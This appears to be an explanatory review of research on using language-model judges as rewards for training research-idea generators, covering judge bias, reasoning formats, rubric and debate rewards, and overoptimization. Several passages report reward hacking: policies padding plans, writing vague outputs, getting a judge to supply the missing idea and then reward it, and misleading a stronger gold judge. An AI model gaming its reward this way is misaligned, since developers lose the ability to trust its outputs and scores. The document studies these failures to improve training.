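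If the errors are independent, a majority of 25 verdicts, each 60% accurate, is right 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. GRPO can benefit from this without repeating any one comparison. A judge may misjudge a particular pair the same way every time, but if its mistakes favour the long idea in some pairs and the short one in others, they push the policy in different directions and would largely cancel over the 112,000 comparisons in one pass of Scientific Thinker's training.

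Errors that share a cause don't cancel. Suppose the judge decides a fraction *w* of pairs on quality and is always right about those. It decides the others by confident tone, which in this example has nothing to do with quality, so it is right about half of them:

accuracy = *w* + (1 − *w*)/2, and therefore *w* = 2 × accuracy − 1

When a judge is 60% accurate, *w*, the share of comparisons decided by quality, is 20%. Tone decides the other 80%, so training pushes the policy four times as hard towards a confident tone as towards better ideas. More comparisons strengthen both effects without changing this ratio.

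| Judge and test | Accuracy | Decided by quality | Left to chance or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, review pairs | 58.0% | 16% | 84% |
| Scientific Judge, citation pairs | 60.6% | 21% | 79% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, review pairs | 62.8% | 26% | 74% |
| IdeaReward, review pairs | 67.8% | 36% | 64% |
| IdeaReward, citation pairs | 72.4% | 45% | 55% |

The calculation is crude because real judges weigh quality and style together, and errors in the labels make every judge look worse than it is. For judges that score ideas separately, the last column also includes ties, which don't change the policy. Still, the calculation shows how much room even the best of these judges leaves for bias, since in this calculation quality decides half of the comparisons only when accuracy reaches 75%.

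Accuracy alone can't show whether the last column contains harmless noise or a single strong preference. Xin and colleagues tried a rule that picks the card mentioning more baselines, the existing methods that an experiment would use for comparison. It scored 57.0% on the review pairs, one point below GPT-5.5. Used as a reward, this rule would train a policy to list as many baselines as possible, regardless of the idea's quality. The same rule scored 44.0% on the citation pairs, so listing more baselines might even make ideas worse by that standard.

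Within a training group, quality probably decides a smaller share of comparisons than in the table, because the benchmark's pairs have a minimum gap in reviews or citations and ideas from one policy may be closer than that. Most existing evaluators could tell the worst rejected submissions from the other rejected ones but had trouble ranking the better ideas.

A shared error will show up in pairs where the worse idea has the suspected feature, but not in repeats of the same comparisons. The test where the model's idea was always better than the human one used such pairs. Xin and colleagues also had IdeaReward and GPT-5.5 each choose the best of seven ideas on 60 topics. Two experts preferred IdeaReward's choice 19 times and GPT-5.5's 11 times, with 30 ties, so IdeaReward's lead could be due to chance. A judge's biases also have far less opportunity to do harm when it chooses among seven finished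 ideas than during a long training run.

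## Making the judge write its reasons before the score

An untrained judge that picks the better research idea about 60% of the time has plenty of room to improve, and the easiest thing to change is its prompt. Developers often tell a judge to write down each output's strengths and weaknesses, or the differences between the outputs, before it gives a verdict.

The main argument for writing the reasons first is that it gives the judge more computation before it scores. A language model writes one token at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If the verdict is the first token, the judge has to compare the outputs and decide in one step. If it writes 300 tokens of analysis first, it gets 300 more steps, and each can build on the text of the earlier ones. A list of points the analysis must cover can also direct the judge to questions it might otherwise skip, such as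 whether anyone could carry out the proposed experiment.

Written reasons also leave a record that people can check. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which judges compare two answers to a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One answer is correct, and the other is more neatly presented but puts 9.11 first. One judge chooses the neater answer, citing better formatting and accuracy. Another chooses the correct one, pointing out that 9.9 is larger than 9.11. A reader can see from these reasons that the first judge's claim about accuracy is false.

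### An example with two research ideas

Suppose the policy has to propose ways to make small language models reason better. Idea X trains a model to check each arithmetic step with a calculator and redo the steps that fail. Idea Y is a "unified framework" that combines memory, planning and self-reflection, with tests on ten benchmarks. The judge's instruction might be:

> Write the main strength and the main weakness of each idea. Then name the difference that matters most for whether the idea would work. Ignore length and order. End with one letter, X or Y.

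The judge might then write:

> Strength of X: it targets a known cause of errors, and a calculator can check every step.
> Weakness of X: it helps only with arithmetic, and similar methods exist.
> Strength of Y: it could apply to many kinds of task.
> Weakness of Y: the plan tests all three parts together, so it can't show which one helps.
> Main difference: X's experiment would be informative even if it failed.
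> Verdict: X

A researcher could check the judge's reasons by looking up whether similar methods exist and reading Y's plan to see if it tests the parts only together. The letter "X" alone would give the researcher nothing to check. During training, though, only the letter becomes a reward, and it doesn't have to follow from the reasons, as Jeong and colleagues' sample of wrong verdicts showed.

### Overconfident labels

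In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested two versions of the judge in Constitutional AI. In the basic version, the judge answered A or B directly, and its probabilities for the two letters became the labels for a reward model. A label of 55% for A meant the choice was close. In the second version, the judge began its answer with "Let's think step-by-step" and gave the letter after its reasoning. Reasoning first made the larger models considerably more accurate on 438 test comparisons.

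However, by the time the judge reached the letter, it had usually already written which response was better, so it gave the matching letter a probability close to 100%. The label no longer showed whether the choice had been close, and policies trained with such labels learned to give more extreme responses. The team therefore clamped the probabilities, lowering any above 60% to 60% and raising any below 40% to 40%. Looser limits of 20% and 80% helped less.

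Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability *p* corresponds to a difference of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) between the two outputs' scores. To match a label of 98%, the reward model's scores must therefore differ by 3.9, while a label of 60% requires a difference of only 0.4.

Clamping would not help a comparative reward in GRPO. If each winner got 0.6 and each loser 0.4, instead of 1 and 0, an idea's average would be 0.4 + 0.2 × its share of wins. Differences within the group would shrink to a fifth of their size, but GRPO would undo this when it divided by the standard deviation. To recover the distinction between close and clear choices, the judge could write several comparisons of the same pair. If X won three out of five, it would get 0.6, and if it won all five, it would get 1. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five chains of reasoning made the judge slightly more accurate, but for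 a group of eight ideas this would take 140 calls instead of 28.

### Reasons can lower accuracy

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this loss of uncertainty in four judges. They asked each judge to give its verdict either directly or after a brief explanation, then averaged the possible verdicts, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the typical spread of its verdicts on a one-point scale was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one.

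The table shows the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences.

| Judge | Scoring separately, direct | Scoring separately, reasons first | Choosing between two, direct | Choosing between two, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
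| Prometheus 2 7B | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

Every judge was less accurate when it gave reasons before scoring the answers separately. When the judges chose between two answers, giving reasons first made the three small ones more accurate but not GPT-4o, except on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o also improved slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing answers is harder for a small model, so reasoning helps it more than losing information about uncertainty hurts it. Even so, each small judge was most accurate when it scored the answers separately and gave no reasons.

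Writing reasons first doesn't reliably help small judges either. When Huang and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to reason before its verdict, its accuracy on RewardBench fell from 68.8% to 58.8%. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model barely changed, from 77.4% to 77.5%. The written reasons help only if the judge can reason well about the outputs.

### Training the judge to reason

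Reinforcement learning can improve that ability. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 22,000 pairs of answers with a known better answer, 17,000 from ordinary user requests and 5,000 from mathematics problems. To create the worse answer to an ordinary request, a model altered the request slightly and answered the altered version, which produced a fluent answer to the wrong question. The team prompted the judge to write its criteria, a detailed comparison and, where useful, its own reference answer, and trained it with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts.

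To reduce position bias, the researchers showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders. In one version, the judge earned a reward only if it chose the right answer both times. The table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, tested on pairs of answers to mathematics, science, coding and similar questions.

| Training | Accuracy in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict changed with the order |
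|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, rewarded separately | 59.2% | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Both orders, rewarded only if both are right | 58.4% | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing both orders did little by itself, but the joint reward reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order by about eight percentage points, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point. Larger judges did better, although they were rewarded for each order separately. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge improved from 65.7% to 72.9%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge from 66.5% to 74.6%. The order still changed 21.9% of the Llama judge's verdicts and 14.5% of the Qwen3 judge's. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the order throughout, so the instruction evidently isn't enough to make a judge impartial.

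Some of the improvement came from the training pairs rather than the written reasoning. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a conventional reward model, which gives a score without any text, from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same pairs. It averaged 66.6% over five sets of test pairs, compared with 69.2% for the reasoning judge. Huang and colleagues made similar comparisons with their own trained judge. On one set of training data, a Llama judge that reasoned scored 84.1% and a conventional reward model scored 83.9%, but with Qwen2.5 the figures were 85.3% and 77.3%. Reasoning seems to help once a judge has been trained for it, though how much varies a lot between models.

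*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write out a discussion between several imaginary evaluators before its verdict. In one training example, two answers both calculate that 20 shirts need 16 hours to dry because 5 shirts need 4. One evaluator prefers the clearer answer, but another objects that shirts dry side by side, so both answers are wrong, and the final verdict is a tie. The training penalises the judge most heavily when most of the evaluators start out right but the discussion leads them to a wrong verdict, so the team evidently expected reasoning to do harm at times. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders 82.6% of the time and the right verdict in both orders 68.0% of the time.

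These judges learned mostly from questions where a mistake in one answer can decide which answer is better. A reference answer helps a judge find an arithmetic error, but research ideas have none. Scientific Judge also learned to reason before its verdict, but it still sometimes relied on a paper's fame.

### Reasons before or after the verdict

The creative-writing experiment by Jia and colleagues suggested that a more accurate judge need not produce a better policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, therefore trained policies with three judge formats and compared the results. The judge wrote a critique and then a verdict in the first format, only a verdict in the second, and a verdict and then a critique in the third.

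The policies answered medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, one at a time. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The team trained two policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight answers per question. The judge was either a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters or GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, served as the gold judge and graded the trained policies on four test sets.

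Two policies, two judges and four test sets gave 16 results for each format. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of the 16, including two ties for first place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a poor critique anchors the verdict. For instance, a weak judge might miss the sentence that gives a drug's dosage, write that the answer omits the dosage, and then mark the criterion as unmet to stay consistent with its critique. If the verdict comes first, the mistaken critique can't affect it.

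The results for the two judges fit this explanation. The verdict-first format won or tied all eight comparisons with the small judge but only four of eight with the larger one. The table shows the average score over the eight results for each judge, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge's format | 3-billion-parameter judge | 20-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 0.341 | 0.352 |
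| Verdict only | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Verdict, then critique | 0.359 | 0.353 |

The format made almost no difference with the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. It is a reasoning model, so it can work through a problem before it writes its answer. If it did so during training, it reasoned before the verdict in all three formats, and that alone could explain the similar scores.

Anchoring doesn't fully explain the small judge's results either. A judge that gives only a verdict has no critique to anchor it, yet this format beat critique-first in just four of the small judge's eight comparisons, losing three and tying one. A critique written after the verdict can't have influenced it, so the further rise from 0.349 to 0.359 must have another cause. The prompts differ in wording, and a judge told to justify its verdict may decide differently. The rise could also be chance.

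Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On one medical test, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.261 with the small judge's verdict first and 0.260 with its critique first, while repeated runs typically varied by 0.005 to 0.010. The clearest gain was on a science test, where the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 0.346 instead of 0.302. The team also tried a 7-billion-parameter policy with a judge of the same size, in single runs. The verdict-first format beat critique-first by at most 0.009 on three tests but scored 0.035 lower on the fourth, so its average was slightly worse.

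The order of critique and verdict also affects how far people can trust the critique. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it. But a judge that has already given its verdict can write a critique to match, so this agreement doesn't show that the critique describes how the judge reached its decision.

### Rating scales and several criteria at once

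Zhang and colleagues also replaced the true-or-false verdict on each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers attribute the gain to fewer ties. With five equally weighted criteria, ratings allow 51 different rewards, while true-or-false verdicts allow only six, which forces at least two of eight answers to tie.

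However, the ratings were not more accurate, since GPT-OSS-20B agreed less with three stronger models when it gave ratings than when it answered true or false. Ties may also matter less than this explanation implies. In one medical run without critiques, 69.4% of the pairs within a group tied, compared with 34.8% when the critique came first, but the trained policies scored almost the same.

The comparison also changed the order of the output along with the type of score, because the rating prompt put the score before the explanation and the true-or-false prompt put the explanation first. The order probably doesn't explain the gain, since it hardly mattered with GPT-OSS-20B, the judge that benefited most from ratings. A scale of 0 to 10 is also unlikely to be the best everywhere. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that the best range of scores varied by judge and dataset.

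A comparative judge could give similar information by stating how much better the winner is. Huang and colleagues had their judge rate the strength of each verdict from 1 to 3. They kept the scale short because the judge drifted towards extreme values during training.

In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the judge assess all the criteria in one call instead of one call for each. This saves computation, but it produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons and made the judge less accurate in 7 of 8 settings. The small judge became more lenient, especially towards criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. On the science questions, ties rose from 32.5% to 57.0% of pairs for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other.

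One possible reason is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on the others. Psychologists described it in human raters in 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites it as a reason to judge criteria separately. A prompt that asks for an idea's novelty, feasibility and likely impact in one list may cause the same problem, because the judge's praise for the idea's novelty is already in its context when it writes about feasibility. Separate calls for each criterion would avoid this but would take 84 calls for a group of eight ideas.

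### Reasons in a comparative judge of ideas

Small judges often compare answers better when they reason first, but training with a small judge that critiques first can produce a worse policy. Differences between the tasks may explain both findings. Checking whether an answer mentions a drug's side effects is close to looking something up, and writing a critique first gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Choosing between two research ideas requires weighing several considerations, and a judge that has to answer immediately may choose by length or tone instead.

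Having a comparative judge write its reasons before the verdict therefore seems worth trying, particularly if the judge was trained to reason, but it shouldn't be the default without a test. Developers can run the judge both ways on pairs of ideas with known outcomes and check which format makes fewer mistakes, and whether those mistakes tend to favor the same kind of idea. If the reasons don't improve the verdicts, leaving them out saves much computation. J1's comparisons settled at around 500 tokens each. At that length, the 112,000 comparisons used to train Scientific Thinker would take about 56 million tokens.

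Such a test would still not show what a policy learns from the verdicts, including whether it learns to write [text that a reasoning judge can easily praise](#). In the closest precedent, by Bai and colleagues, the policy trained on reasoned comparisons was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on direct comparisons. But for the reasoned comparisons they also used a different judge model and clamped its probabilities, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

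The missing experiment would train the same policy on the same research prompts with one comparative judge, changing only whether the judge gives a letter alone, reasons and then a letter, or a letter and then reasons. It would need several runs of each format, a judge with its private reasoning switched off, and human experts to compare the final ideas without knowing which policy wrote them. The letter-then-reasons format would serve as a check, because reasons written after the letter can't affect it. If the policy trained with that format differed clearly from the letter-only policy, the wording of the prompt would be the likely cause, and it could also explain any gain from putting the reasons first.

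## Judging research plans by checklist and by debate

A judge that only compares research ideas with one another has no outside standard for them, even if it writes out its reasons. Published papers can provide one, since each shows at least one workable approach to its problem. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn papers into checklists and rewarded research plans for meeting them. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) rewarded an idea when a panel of model agents decided that it matched the method of a real paper. Both systems score each idea against a fixed target rather than against rival ideas, although the training algorithm still subtracts the group's mean reward.

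### From a published paper to ten requirements

Goel and colleagues, working at Meta, wanted a model that could write a plan for a research goal a scientist had already chosen. To collect goals, they had Llama 4 Maverick pick out up to three insights from each paper. For each insight, it described the problem the researchers had faced without revealing their solution, listed 15 requirements for a good plan, and summarised the paper's own approach. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each list to ten requirements and kept the best set for each paper. The team drew 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers and built separate collections from medical papers and arXiv preprints.

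One of the goals is to find a way to automatically improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The first five items in its rubric repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation and the ability to handle many tools. The other five cover features that are not in the goal, such as learning about the tools by trial and error and a rule for stopping once successive versions of the documentation barely differ.

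The policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, receives only the goal. The grader is a frozen copy of the same model from before training, but it also receives the rubric and the summary of the paper's approach. This extra information makes self-grading plausible, because checking a plan for a stopping rule is easier than working out that the plan needs one.

### How the grader reaches a score

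The grader starts by listing the plan's weaknesses. Goel and colleagues added this step because models small enough to run on their own machines were too lenient, and it brought the grader closer to Claude Sonnet 4, although writing a critique first doesn't help every judge. The grader then takes the ten items one at a time, finds the part of the plan that deals with each, and checks that part against seven guidelines:

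- It covers everything in the item.
- It explains in detail how to do the work.
- It has no overlooked flaws.
- It gives good reasons for the approach.
- It is no more costly or complicated than necessary.
- It raises no ethical problems.
- It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

For each item, the grader lists the guidelines that the plan violates, and the item counts only if that list is empty. The reward is

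reward = items satisfied / total items − 1 if the plan breaks the format rules

Suppose a plan addresses eight of the ten items but is vague about two of them and needlessly complicated on a third. Only five items count, so the reward is 0.5. If the plan also exceeds the 750-word limit, the reward falls to −0.5.

Both the rubric and the guidelines contributed to the results. In tests on a smaller policy, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, training with the full method raised the share of satisfied items from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share reached only 20.9% when the grader had no paper-specific items and 19.8% when the grader had no guidelines.

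### The word limit and the early stop

A checklist encourages longer plans, because they have more chances to satisfy an item. Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so the team introduced the 750-word limit. The limit didn't restrict how long the policy could reason before writing the plan. However, the policy can still pack more components into 750 words.

The grader's scores kept rising during training. Claude Sonnet 4, the gold judge, scored the same plans, but its scores no longer kept pace after about step 120. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the smaller grader may have wrongly rewarded. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100. Stopping early was an important safeguard because they had also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, as the smaller policy did better without it.

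Some errors remained. On the guideline about cost and effort, the training grader rated the plans as more efficient over time, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient. The plans for the tool-documentation goal show how this can happen. The untrained policy proposed to learn from logs of past tool use. The trained policy added a model that tries out the tools itself, which satisfied the trial-and-error item, but it also added a knowledge graph linking the tools, live trials of each documentation update and a separate software container for every tool. GPT-5 raised its count of satisfied items from two to five, and Claude Sonnet 4 raised its count from four to six. Both still failed the trained plan on handling many tools without a large increase in computing costs.

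The paper-specific items probably add to this complexity, since each one can reward the policy for including another component. Model judges compared two small policies, one trained with the full method and the other on the general guidelines alone. The full-method policy won 85.3% of comparisons on soundness but only 16.2% on feasibility.

### What 225 hours of expert reading found

For the main test, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and original policies for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each goal, at 45 minutes per assessment, or 225 hours in total. According to the paper's abstract, the experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals, but the results section gives 70% as the share of individual assessments. The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

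| Criterion | Trained model's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to give better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The low feasibility score supports Claude Sonnet 4's judgment that the plans had become less efficient. The experts found this fault in a version of the policy from before the overall scores diverged, so a total score can look good while one of its components gets worse.

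All three experts agreed on 33 goals, favouring the trained model on 31 and the original on two. If each expert had independently favoured the trained model with a probability of 70%, all three would have agreed on about 37 goals, favouring the trained model on 34 and the original on three. The experts therefore shared a general preference for the trained model but agreed little about which goals it handled better, though ties may have lowered the number of unanimous verdicts. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of the much larger Grok 4 for 59.6% of goals.

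These are good results for a policy trained by a copy of itself, and human experts are a better check than the jury of language models that assessed Scientific Thinker. But nobody carried out the plans. When Si and colleagues had researchers execute model-written ideas, the ideas' review scores fell sharply. Plans with unnecessary steps may be especially likely to fall short of expectations when carried out.

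Only language models evaluated the plans in fields outside machine learning, and their judgments depended on the format. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's assessments of the three trained policies, each on goals from its own field.

| Source of goals | Rubric items satisfied, before training | After training | Trained plan preferred side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning papers | 23.2% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
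| arXiv preprints | 24.1% | 27.9% | 29.3% |
| Medical papers | 38.8% | 43.5% | 28.5% |

All three policies improved when Claude Sonnet 4 scored their plans by the rubric. When it compared plans directly, it usually didn't prefer the trained plans for the preprints and medical papers, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred them in 56% to 69% of comparisons. Claude may be wrong here, because on the machine-learning goals, where human verdicts exist, it agreed with the experts' majority only 50.0% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5. Even so, a higher rubric score evidently doesn't guarantee a plan that every competent judge would prefer.

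### A panel that checks an idea against a real paper

Salimi and colleagues used the published approach as a whole, instead of breaking it into separate requirements as a rubric does. Their policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, received a research question that a language model had extracted from a conference paper, without any hint of the paper's solution. The reward was 1 if the judge decided that the policy's idea matched the paper's method, and 0 otherwise. The team chose this task because language models seem better at recognising similarity than at judging novelty.

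The judge consists of three copies of GPT-OSS-120B with different instructions. Two act as analysts, who each list the main elements of the paper's method, compare them with the idea and respond to each other's arguments. Their instructions exclude datasets, evaluation procedures and performance figures from the comparison. The third copy, the evaluator, then summarises both positions and gives the verdict.

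In one example, the question was how to estimate mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Both the paper and the idea used normalizing flows, neural networks that reshape a simple probability distribution into a complicated one. The first analyst leaned towards rejection because the paper had a theoretical guarantee and an application to designing experiments, and the idea had neither. The second argued that these were secondary and that the central method was the same. The first analyst changed its view, and the evaluator gave a reward of 1.

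### What perfect precision cost

To choose a judge, the team collected 177 ideas from training runs, including some that had fooled earlier judges, and had seven experts label each as a match or not. They measured precision, the share of accepted ideas that were real matches, and recall, the share of real matches that the judge accepted. A single call to the model had a precision of 0.85. Precision rose to 0.906 with one analyst and to 1.00 with two analysts and an evaluator.

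Recall fell from 0.49 with the single call to 0.30 with the final panel. The published figures imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas were real matches, which gives the approximate counts in the last two columns.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Matches accepted | Others accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 27 | 5 |
| Staged novelty review | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 23 | 3 |
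| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 17 | 0 |

The panel thus avoided about five wrong acceptances but lost about ten correct ones, making it less accurate overall than a single call. Salimi and colleagues accept this tradeoff because a policy can learn to exploit a wrong acceptance, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. This fits the earlier evidence that consistent errors do more damage than random ones.

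But wrong rejections also hurt training. Suppose one idea in ten is a real match. With a recall of 0.49, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one correctly rewarded idea, and with 0.30 about a fifth do. If all eight ideas get 0, the policy learns nothing from the group. The rejections may also be biased. If the panel is more likely to accept a matching idea when it uses the paper's vocabulary, the policy would learn to write in that vocabulary.

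The perfect precision may not hold on new cases, because the team tried over 50 prompts and measured precision on the same 177 cases it had used to test every change. The figure is also based on only about 17 accepted ideas. Panels with two, four and six analysts all had perfect precision, while a panel with three scored 0.962, a difference of less than one wrong acceptance per run. Testing the finished judge on new cases would give a fairer estimate.

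Precision also depends on how common real matches are. They made up nearly a third of the test cases but may be much rarer in training. If 20 of 1,000 ideas were real matches, the panel would accept about six of them. A false-acceptance rate of 2% among the other 980 would add about 20 undeserved rewards. The panel wrongly accepted none of the roughly 122 non-matching ideas in the test, but that sample is too small to rule out a 2% rate. The true rate may well be lower, particularly since the test deliberately included outputs that had fooled other judges.

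### Padding, vagueness and a judge that supplied the answer

While refining the judge, Salimi and colleagues found that the policy had learned several ways to earn rewards without producing better ideas. Some outputs were far too long. Others were full of specific but irrelevant detail, or so vague that they could fit many methods. In the most extreme case, the outputs contained no real idea but led the judge to supply one in its own reasoning and then reward it.

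The average reward in that run stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose quickly to almost 1. The team discovered the problem by reading outputs that had received a reward of 1, and they changed the judge to prevent it. If they had not read the outputs, they could have mistaken the rise for a breakthrough.

The fixed target contributed to this failure because the judge was given the paper's abstract and could draw on the correct answer, which isn't available to a judge that only compares the policy's ideas. Giving a judge more information makes checking easier, but it also gives the judge more material to fill gaps in a poor output.

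### How experts rated the ideas

The final test used 30 open questions from doctoral students. Experts rated anonymised ideas from 1 to 5.

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Trained to imitate examples | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Trained with the debate reward, best of ten | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

Training on matches with existing papers did not make the ideas seem less original. The papers came out after the policy's knowledge cutoff, so the policy couldn't recall them and had to come up with similar methods itself.

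However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and then selected the one it judged most novel. This selection could account for some of its lead in novelty, and the experts did not rate the trained model's ideas without it. The team also gives no margins of error for the averages. Feasibility was slightly lower than for the original model, as it was for Meta's plans.

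### Fixed targets and good alternatives

With a fixed target, unlike with Scientific Thinker's share of wins, eight poor ideas can all score zero, and the average reward can rise during training. A fixed target also limits the influence of style, because a confident tone raises the score only if it persuades the judge that an idea meets a requirement or matches a method.

The disadvantage is that a published solution is only one of many possible ones. Salimi and colleagues' instructions for extracting research questions include the example of finding a more efficient way to predict how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein. The paper in the example uses a graph neural network, which represents molecules as networks of connected atoms. An equally good method that didn't use a graph neural network would get a reward of 0 because it wouldn't match the published solution. Salimi and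 colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour ideas that resemble well-known literature over more radical ones.

A rubric is more forgiving, since a different approach can still satisfy most of the items. Meta's grader is also instructed to accept other valid design choices. But the tool-documentation example shows that the problem remains. The trained policy's plan guarded against needless edits by accepting a change only if it clearly improved test results. Claude Sonnet 4 called this well motivated but failed the item because the rubric specified comparing successive versions of the documentation, which the plan didn't do. The experts considered 84% of rubric items necessary for a good plan, so in their judgment a good plan could omit the other 16%.

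| Situation | Share of wins | Checklist from a paper | Match with a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight ideas are poor | Some still get high rewards | All can get low rewards | All can get 0 |
| A good idea differs from the published one | It can win | It may lose some items | It gets 0 |
| An idea contains unnecessary detail | This can decide a close comparison | This can persuade the grader on some items | This can fool a weak judge |

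Fixed targets therefore seem better suited to planning work towards a set goal than to finding unexpected ideas. They also need a suitable published paper for every training question, whereas a comparative judge can rank ideas for questions nobody has answered yet.

A general checklist avoids both restrictions. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes one whose nine items, including feasibility, risks, method, innovation and length, apply to every idea. The judge marks each item as met or not met. For every failed item, it identifies the passage at fault, explains the problem and suggests a correction, and the policy uses these comments to write a new draft. Training rewards both the first draft and the revision. In evaluations judged only by language models, the trained 4-billion-parameter model met the item on risks 35% of the time and the item on method 58% of the time after one revision. The untrained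 model, given the same kind of feedback, met them 19% and 39% of the time.

General checklist items don't penalise an unusual method, but a weak idea can satisfy many of them by including the expected parts. The scoring rule can also create bad incentives. In *EvoIdeator*, five of the nine items are primary. If an idea meets at least four of these, the reward counts only the primary items; otherwise, it counts all nine. According to the published formula, an idea that meets all nine items gets 5 points, while one that fails two primary items but meets the other seven gets 7. If the training code follows that formula, a policy can get a higher reward by leaving out an idea's risks and evaluation plan than by including them.

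## When the trained model learns to please a reasoning judge

Goel and colleagues knew when to stop training their research planner because a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the plans separately. This safeguard fails if the policy learns to mislead the stronger model too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Meta and Yale in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring also misled a stronger model.

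### A gold judge and its smaller copies

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large reward model in place of human labellers, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the smaller models. During training, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose and then fell.

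Liu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 chatbot answers from 0 to 9, reasoning at length before each score. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters then learned to predict these scores. Some gave only a number. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a process called distillation. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

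reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

with −1 for an invalid score. A judge that missed by three points still earned 0.89, so this reward mainly punished large errors. In practice, the GRPO stage mostly taught the judges to finish their answers properly, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies: a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen models with 7 and 4 billion. The policies trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on requests that the judges had not seen in training. The gold judge periodically scored their answers to another 1,000 requests. A full run took about 120 hours and, with a reasoning judge, used 64 GPUs, half of them to run the judge.

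### Almost equal on a fixed test

Before training any policies, the team compared the small judges' scores with the gold judge's on 738 existing answers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at chance level.

| Judge's parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 4 billion | 0.87 | 0.86 |
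| 8 billion | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 14 billion | 0.88 | – |

The 14-billion-parameter model had started at 0.42, so training on the gold judge's scores helped a great deal. But reasoning made little difference, and at 4 billion parameters the judge without reasoning did slightly better. A developer with only this table would have little reason to use the extra computation.

### Two ways for training to go wrong

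The policies trained against judges without reasoning repeated the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found. Most reached the maximum reward of 9 from their own judge, but the gold judge's scores rose at first and then dropped sharply. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and dropped later, but they still dropped even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

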